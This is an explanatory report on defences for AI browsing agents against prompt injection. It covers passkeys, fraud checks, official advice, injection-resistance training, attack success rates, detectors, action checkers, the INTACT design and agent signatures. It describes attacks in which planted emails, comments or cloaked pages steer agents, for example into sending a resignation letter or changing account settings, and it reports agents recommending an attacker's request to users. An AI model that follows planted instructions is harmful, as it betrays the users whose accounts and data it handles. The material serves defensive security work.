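Passwords and six-digit codes are text, so a person or an agent can enter them on the wrong page. A passkey replaces this text with a cryptographic key. It follows the FIDO standard that CISA recommends, and works like this:

1. When the user registers with a site, their device or password manager creates two linked keys. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user.
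2. At login, the site sends a random challenge. The browser passes it on together with the domain of the site that sent it.
3. The device looks for a key registered with that domain and signs the challenge, usually after the user provides a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature.

A fake bank at a different domain can't get a signature that the real bank would accept, even if the page fools the user, the agent or both, because neither chooses which key to use. The agent also can't type the private key into a form, since it never receives the key as text.

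Passkeys would have defeated the fake login pages in MUZZLE and Guardio's bank test if the real sites had accepted no other login method. But many sites also accept a password or let users regain access by email. An attacker can exploit these weaker routes, especially if the hijacked agent can read the user's inbox. Passkeys also don't protect a card number or social security number entered on a fake page.

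### Why passkeys don't protect an open session

A passkey proves that the right person logged in, but not who causes the requests that follow. The site accepts those requests because they carry the session cookie.

Suppose a user signs in to GitHub with a passkey. Twenty minutes later, their agent reads a malicious comment and opens the settings of a private project. GitHub receives the request from the same browser in the same valid session, so it may have no reason to ask for the passkey again. The attacker doesn't need to steal the passkey or the session cookie.

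Shorter login sessions give a hijacked agent less time to use the account. A site can also ask for the user's passkey again before a sensitive action, such as changing a recovery address. A hijacked agent usually can't provide the user's fingerprint or PIN, so the attack has to involve the user at that point.

But an ordinary passkey prompt shows the site and not the action, so a user who has just asked an agent to work on that site may assume the prompt is part of the task and approve it. Sites also rarely ask for another login before showing information, so an agent can often read and leak data without triggering a prompt.

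### Bank fraud checks

A bank can check both the login and the payment. At login, it may look at the device, the network address and the customer's usual location. An agent in the customer's own browser matches all of these. A cloud agent may fail these checks because it connects from an unfamiliar machine in a data centre, even when the customer sent it.

A bank may be able to recognise from its behaviour that an agent is operating an account, but this doesn't show whether the customer or an attacker chose the action.

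Payment checks are more reliable. A large transfer to a new recipient is unusual whether the customer or an agent makes it, and the bank can delay it or ask the customer to approve it on their phone. European Union rules generally require the bank to show the customer the amount and the recipient, which an ordinary passkey prompt does not include. The approval is valid only for that payment.

Small payments are often exempt from this approval, and Zscaler's fake $3 licence would not look unusual anyway. If an agent buys a watch from a fake shop, the customer may approve the payment because they were expecting to pay for a watch. Payment fraud checks also don't stop an agent from reading a bank statement and sending it to someone else.

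### Official advice

Government advice focuses on limiting the damage. David C tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove, and to beware of any whose maker claims it can "stop" these attacks. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

David C also recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, it should have only the privileges that the organisation would give that person. An agent that reads emails from strangers would therefore have no access to the payment system. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent much of what browsing agents do, since most pages contain text from third parties. A company can still apply it to individual tasks, for instance by having an agent read suppliers' emails and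 a person enter the payments.

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from ASD's ACSC, suggests that organisations consider lower-risk ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. New Business summarises the guidance as advice to start small, use agents only for low-risk tasks and apply established security controls from the outset. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* points out that supervision has limits because agents can act faster than people can review their actions.

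Britain's National Cyber Security Centre added more specific interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things that nobody had authorised. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, lists its main recommendations:

- Run higher-risk agents in an isolated environment, and block network connections by default where possible.
- Give each agent its own identity, with access to only what the task requires and credentials that expire soon.
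- Count signed-in sessions when working out how much damage an agent could do.
- Monitor and log what agents do, and be able to stop them immediately.
- Don't rely solely on safeguards built into the model.

The advice on identities and sessions addresses the gap that passkeys leave. An agent with its own limited account can misuse only what that account can open, rather than everything the employee can. However, much of this advice suits companies that run their own agents, because a company that buys a browser extension usually can't redesign the environment the agent runs in. The nearest equivalent is a separate browser profile, signed in only to accounts created for the agent.

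### Should companies block agentic browsers?

*Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, a late 2025 report by Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts of the research firm Gartner, gave stricter advice, telling companies to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the reasons included prompt injection, passwords lost to phishing sites and sensitive data sent to AI vendors. They also included mistakes that involve no attacker, such as booking the wrong flight, and the risk that employees might have the browser complete their security training for them.

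The gaps in existing services support Gartner's caution. If a company's tools can't detect a hijacked agent, keeping agents off its computers is one of the few controls it can enforce reliably. As an alternative, Gartner suggested assessing the AI service behind each browser to decide whether its security was acceptable. Will Tran of the software security company Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that this would be extremely difficult because vendors don't let customers audit how their models work.

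Critics mainly doubt that a ban would last. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans "are rarely sustainable long-term strategies" and recommended assessing individual services instead. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the ban futile because AI agents are already part of common workplace tools. Employees may also use agents on their own devices, where the employer has less control. Randolph Barr of the security company Cequence told TechNewsWorld that people tend to try such tools at home before using them at work.

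Defining what to ban is also hard. Thurrott's *Gartner* notes that Gartner's definition covers Microsoft Edge and, increasingly, Chrome, which many companies could not easily give up. A company that had blocked only Atlas, one of the browsers Gartner named, would now be blocking nothing, even though Atlas's agent features survive in other OpenAI products.

A ban on particular features or uses is easier to maintain. Companies can switch off agent modes and restrict extensions in the browsers they manage. *Mozilla's Firefox Enterprise lets companies block shadow AI in the browser* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a new product that blocks AI tools the company has not approved. A company could let agents research public websites while keeping them out of payroll, email and customer records. This would lose some convenience but remove most of what an attacker could steal.

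Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn its advice. Google's *Complimentary 2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* promotes a later Gartner report on centrally managed company browsers and their growing range of AI security features. Gartner expects adoption of these browsers to rise from 10% to 25% by 2028. In that report, Gartner presents them as a way for companies to control AI in the browser, but it doesn't say that agentic browsers have become safe.

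### What each service can stop

| Service | What it inspects | What it can still stop or limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filtering | Senders, links, attachments and wording | Some instructions sent by email | Pages the agent finds itself; plain text from a genuine account |
| Address and domain lists | The address of a page | Known phishing and malware sites, even after a hijacking | New addresses; comments on reputable sites |
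| Link scanners | A separate copy of the page | Copied login pages and malicious scripts | Cloaked or private pages; instructions that look like ordinary text |
| File scanners | A file's contents and behaviour | Malware that an agent downloads | Documents that contain only a planted instruction |
| Endpoint protection | Files and programs on the device | Malware, and suspicious programs started by an agent | Actions inside the browser; cloud agents |
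| Data-loss monitoring | Sensitive data leaving the company | Recognisable data in uploads and forms | Reworded data; access granted to an outsider; cloud agents |
| Login codes | A code entered at login | Logins with only a stolen password | Codes that the user or agent gives away; open sessions |
| Passkeys | A signature tied to the site's domain | Theft of logins through fake pages | Open sessions; weaker ways to log in or recover the account |
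| Bank fraud checks | The device, recipient, amount and account history | Large or unusual payments | Small or expected payments; reading account data |

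## How much protection do defences built for agents add?

Vendors have made planted instructions much less likely to work. In a browser test Anthropic published in September 2026, no attack succeeded against its newest model when every safeguard was on. But that test reused attacks written for an older model, and attackers who adapt to their target have done far better against coding agents. Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach is more dependable, though it makes the agent less useful.

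### Training the model

Developers train a model against prompt injection by giving it tasks in which a page or email contains a planted instruction, and rewarding it for finishing the user's task without following that instruction. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to resist injections.

The training needs a supply of new attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it automated this for Atlas:

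1. An AI attacker writes a planted instruction, for example in an email.
2. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the instruction and tries again. Its own training rewards it for attacks that work.
4. OpenAI trains the agent against the successful attacks and updates the product.

In OpenAI's example, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead. After an update, the agent noticed the injection and told the user. OpenAI's method resembles MUZZLE, but OpenAI can see agent reasoning that an outside attacker normally can't. The method doesn't depend on the Atlas browser, so it can still be used after Atlas is gone.

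OpenAI doesn't expect training to finish the job. Iqbal quotes its view that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Attack rates in late 2026

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both. In the table, "per attempt" is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and "within 15" is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

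| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Rate without injection safeguards | Rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% per attempt | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 10 | 2.09% per attempt | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Same | 10 | 0.28% per attempt | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Operating a desktop, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% per attempt | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, 40 scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% per attempt | 12.80% |
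| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% within 15 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 9.2% within 15, on Google's public service | Not reported |

The safeguards in the browser rows were a detector and a checker of proposed actions, a combination Anthropic calls "auto mode". In the desktop and coding rows, only the detector was on.

Gray Swan, a security firm, built its benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people had submitted in public competitions and that worked on several models. The attacks covered coding, desktop use and other tools. Most of the models from other companies had attack success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Those companies' public services may have included extra safeguards, so the gap between vendors is approximate.

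A benchmark score can also change while the model stays the same. The Decoder reported a prompt injection success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. By September, after Gray Swan had added hundreds of newer attacks, the rate was 4.8%.

Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a separate model released in September, reports that it roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 is more resistant than earlier Haiku models but did worse than Anthropic's larger models on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when operating a desktop.

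*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the October score for OpenAI's model, which implies a failure rate of 2.87%. Fable 5.1's rate in the browser was 2.64%, but on a different test, and such scores can rank the two models only if the attempts and safeguards match.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon may be harder to hijack than either. The security company PromptArmor says it knows of only one benchmark in which any attack on that model succeeded, its own *FrontierBreach*, which consists of long office tasks. PromptArmor has an interest in advertising the strength of its attacks, and its claim reveals little about how often Gemini fails in a browser.

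### What the zero means

The 0% in the browser test is good evidence of protection against the kinds of attack it contained. Professional testers wrote the attacks, the model was not trained on the environments, and Anthropic selected environments in which the agent would always encounter the attack. But the testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode.

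The sample is also small. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random selection of real attacks, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

Auto mode also runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where a commissioned test likewise found an attack success rate of 0.00%. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how a researcher then broke auto mode with a targeted attack in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. A coding agent can run programs, so this result doesn't carry over directly to a browser, but it shows how much a fixed set of attacks can miss.

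When Anthropic's filters suspect that a request to Fable 5.1 concerns hacking or biology, an older model answers instead. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, and 20 of the 29 successful attacks were against it. Attacks succeeded in roughly one in six of the attempts where Opus 4.8 took over, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. A user who picks Fable 5.1, the most resistant model, may therefore get a less resistant one on some pages. Part of the difference may be because Opus 4.8 is the immediate successor of the model that the attacks were written for.

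### What happens over many attempts

If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). An attacker can easily make 100 attempts by posting 100 comments or emailing 100 people. In late 2025, Anthropic said of its own browser extension that a 1% attack success rate still represents meaningful risk.

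Real attempts are not independent, so this sum is usually too pessimistic. In the test that The Decoder covered, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given about 38% and 99%. (The second 63% is a coincidence.)

Attacks never succeed in some scenarios and succeed repeatedly in others. The 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the browser test came from only ten scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, with the same overall success rate, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can keep using it, so the share of scenarios with any successful attack matters to defenders as well as the average success rate.

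Models have improved on this measure too. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios (14%).

### Detectors that read the page first

The detector between the harness and the model can be a small classifier, a large language model, or a probe. Anthropic uses a probe to flag text that looks like an injected instruction.

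When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it tested the model with and without safeguards against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the browser extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For the three other models tested, the improved safeguards cut the rate by between 80% and 86%. The original safeguards had very little effect, so the presence of a detector is almost no evidence of how well a product is protected.

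In the coding test, a good detector cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. That attacker had trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which is far more help than most criminals would have.

BrowseSafe is a detector for browsing agents, and Perplexity has published both the model and the benchmark behind it. Many earlier detectors learned from short, one-line attacks, and Zhang and colleagues found that they miss attacks buried in a full web page. The team therefore built more realistic examples:

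1. They took text from real websites, removed personal details and wrapped it in page code in one of eight styles. Anonymised data from a browsing agent with millions of users guided the choice of pages.
2. They added harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden fields, to every page. A detector that reacts to anything hidden would then raise false alarms.
3. For the malicious pages, they either hid an instruction in the page's code or had a language model rewrite visible text so that the instruction matched the page's topic.

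The dataset contains 14,719 pages, 11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing. The attacks range from direct commands to text that imitates the markers separating the developer's instructions from the page's content.

Large reasoning models can do fairly well on such pages but take too long to check every page while a user waits. The BrowseSafe detector checks parts of a page in parallel and treats an alarm on any part as an alarm on the whole page. In a study of more than 20 models, Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed existing detectors on their benchmark. It had an advantage because its training pages were produced in the same way as the test pages. The nine detectors that missed so many of MUZZLE's attacks had also done almost perfectly in their developers' own tests.

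### Why most alarms would be false

Detectors have a second problem, which a benchmark can hide because it contains so many malicious pages. Suppose one page in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million pages:

- 100 pages are malicious, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 999,900 pages are harmless, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

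Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are correct. An agent that reads 50 pages a day would raise a false alarm every two days and a correct one about every seven months. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one harmless page in 11,000. DataSentinel, one of the detectors tested against MUZZLE, wrongly flagged about one in 18.

Checking a page in pieces increases the chance of a false alarm. If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of ten independent pieces, it will flag almost 10% of harmless pages. Operators can often adjust a detector's threshold to get fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, or the reverse. But Zhang and colleagues point out that many commercial models give only a verdict, without a score to which operators could apply a threshold.

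A detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a page is malicious from 0.01% to 0.9%, but showing every alarm to the user would be a mistake. The software could instead send flagged pages to a slower second detector. If that detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 45% of the pages that both flagged would be malicious. The agent could also keep reading a flagged page but lose permission to submit anything until the task ends.

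### Checking the proposed action

A separate checker can examine an agent's next action, whatever text led to it. Google described one for Chrome in December 2025. After Gemini plans a step, a second model judges whether the step serves the user's request, and can veto it if it doesn't. The second model sees only a description of the proposed action, not the page's text, so instructions planted in the page can't reach it directly.

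Anthropic's auto mode pairs its probes, which check what comes in, with a classifier that can block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. In the browser test, attacks on the older Fable 5 succeeded in 18 of 110 scenarios without safeguards. With auto mode, one of 1,100 attempts succeeded. The test measured the two checks only together, so it doesn't show how much the classifier adds.

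A checker is most effective when the attacker's action is unrelated to the task, such as changing a recovery address when the user asked for a summary. It has little basis for flagging an action that fits the request, and AgentBait's attacks worked best with such actions.

### Limits on sites and accounts

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. It keeps one list of sites the agent may read and a shorter list of sites where it may also click and type. To add a site, the agent needs approval from a separate component that doesn't see web content. If a user asks the agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients, the recipe site might be on the first list and the supermarket on the second. A planted comment on the recipe site could influence the order, but it couldn't send the agent to the user's bank.

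Google published this design without attack success rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Iqbal points out that although Chrome hides embedded frames from the agent when they come from sites unrelated to the task, an advertiser's script can write text into the main page itself. The browser then treats that text as the site's own, so the agent would read it.

Stricter defences that track data between sites, such as SOPGuard and SPIDES, can stop more leaks but interrupt the user more often or need help from websites. The simplest limit is still to give the agent no access to valuable accounts, although a signed-out agent can buy from a fake shop if it has a card number.

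### Reading one element at a time

Iqbal's defence, INTACT, published in October 2026, builds on what browsers already know about each part of a page. A paragraph can cause an agent to submit a form only because the model reads the two together, so INTACT separates them:

1. As the page loads, INTACT records which party's script created or changed each element. Anything from a third party counts as untrusted.
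2. It labels what each element can do, such as open a link or accept text.
3. It shows the model one element at a time, together with the user's task and a list of the steps planned so far. The model decides what to do with that element without seeing the text of any other.
4. Ordinary software carries out a step only if that element allows it, and asks the user before acting on a third party's element.

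If an advertisement contains an instruction to press the site's "delete account" button, the model reads the instruction while it is evaluating the advertisement. At most, it can propose clicking the advertisement. The instruction is no longer in its input when it evaluates the button.

Defences that separate trusted from untrusted text must first identify who wrote each part of a page, which browsers record poorly. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Such errors weaken defences that hide untrusted text but still show the model the rest of the page at once. In a test of one such defence, Untrusted Content Masking, a single wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

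Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with added attacks. INTACT reduced the share of attacks that got through the planning stage from 73.1% with an ordinary design to 12.8%, and each of the remaining attacks still needed the user's consent. The separation disrupted 3.7% of tasks because some steps make sense only alongside other text on the page. It also slows the agent down, although checking elements in parallel could recover most of the lost time.

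INTACT treats whatever the site's own server delivers as trusted. Many forums deliver visitors' comments from their own servers, so a planted comment may count as the forum's text and not trigger a request for consent. The comment still couldn't direct the agent to another element. INTACT also doesn't cover dishonest sites, such as fake shops, or attacks spread over several pages, as in WebTrap.

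### Do users read what they approve?

Many of these defences end by asking the user to approve an action, so their protection depends on how carefully people answer. Chrome's agent, for example, asks before opening certain sensitive sites (such as banking sites), signing in with a saved password or completing a purchase. If users approved nine out of ten of the malicious requests that INTACT passes on to them, about 11.5% of the attacks would succeed instead of none.

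The best large-scale evidence comes from browser warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to users of Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and a tenth of Firefox's. But they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with a third of Firefox's. One possible reason for this difference is that Firefox could remember a user's decision about a site, while Chrome kept showing the same warning. So people heed some warnings, but they most easily ignore the ones they see often and find harmless.

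Approval requests from agents are more like the second kind, because most of them concern something the user wanted. Anthropic said in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who approves 93 requests out of 100 gets little practice at spotting the bad ones. Anthropic introduced auto mode partly to reduce the number of requests.

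An agent's approval request is also worse than a browser warning in that the warning is designed to stop the user, whereas the agent has usually already judged the step to be a good idea. In Hossen's tests, agents that the server had blocked then recommended the attacker's request to the user.

The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often. INTACT limits these requests to the riskiest steps, which it identifies by where a page element came from and what it can do. A request that names the recipient and the amount gives the user more to check than "continue with checkout", which is easy to approve without thinking. The browser should fill in those details itself, because a hijacked agent may describe the action wrongly.

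### Should an agent identify itself?

Cloaking makes it hard to decide how an agent should present itself to websites. If a site can't recognise the agent, it can't single it out for an attack, but it also can't choose to let it in, and many sites block automated visitors they don't trust.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that the web infrastructure company Cloudflare has promoted, replaces the agent's easily copied name with a signature:

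1. The agent's vendor creates two linked keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other on its own website.
2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site looks up the vendor's public key and checks the signature.

OpenAI's former ChatGPT agent signed its requests with a private key, which an impostor doesn't have. A stolen signature soon expires and doesn't work on other sites. This is a clear improvement for an honest shop or bank, which could admit agents from vendors it trusts, give them read-only access and record which agent did what. But a signature doesn't show that the user wanted a particular action, and a hijacked agent's requests still carry a valid one.

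The same signature lets a hostile site identify an agent without guessing. An attacker who relies on screen size or mouse movements will sometimes show the attack to a scanner by mistake. An attacker who waits for a valid signature from a particular vendor avoids this, because outside security companies can't produce that signature however well they imitate the product. Since the vendor can, it would have to run its own scanners and decoy agents and sign their requests with the same key as its customers' agents.

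Disguising agents often backfired in the fingerprinting studies, and website operators object to it. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing the company of passing off Comet's shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

A browser could sign requests to known banks and shops but send unsigned ones to unfamiliar sites, where the risk of cloaking is greatest and the agent usually only needs to read. The browser should choose which sites receive signatures, since a hostile site could otherwise request one. Sites could still recognise a cloud agent by its vendor's known addresses, and small honest sites might still turn the agent away.

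### Fetching the page both ways

The vendor could also fetch an unfamiliar page twice, once as a signed agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the copies, as PARALLAX does. This is a useful check on public pages, but a difference is only weak evidence of an attack. About one in 20 popular sites changes its content for a visitor identifying as ChatGPT-User, usually for harmless reasons, and others block it. If one site in 10,000 were cloaking an attack, there would be several hundred harmless differences for each malicious one.

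The software can give the model only the text that appears in both the agent's copy of the page and the ordinary browser's copy, so it doesn't have to judge the differences between them. This would remove any instruction sent only to agents, along with some harmless notes for AI readers. To get the instruction through, an attacker would have to send it to ordinary browsers too, where any scanner could find it.

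The second visit raises all the same difficulties with disguise. It also doubles the traffic to the site and can't cover everything an agent does. Opening a one-time link twice may break it, and users won't want to submit an order twice to compare the confirmation pages. An attacker could therefore show both visitors the same harmless product page and put the planted instruction in the checkout.
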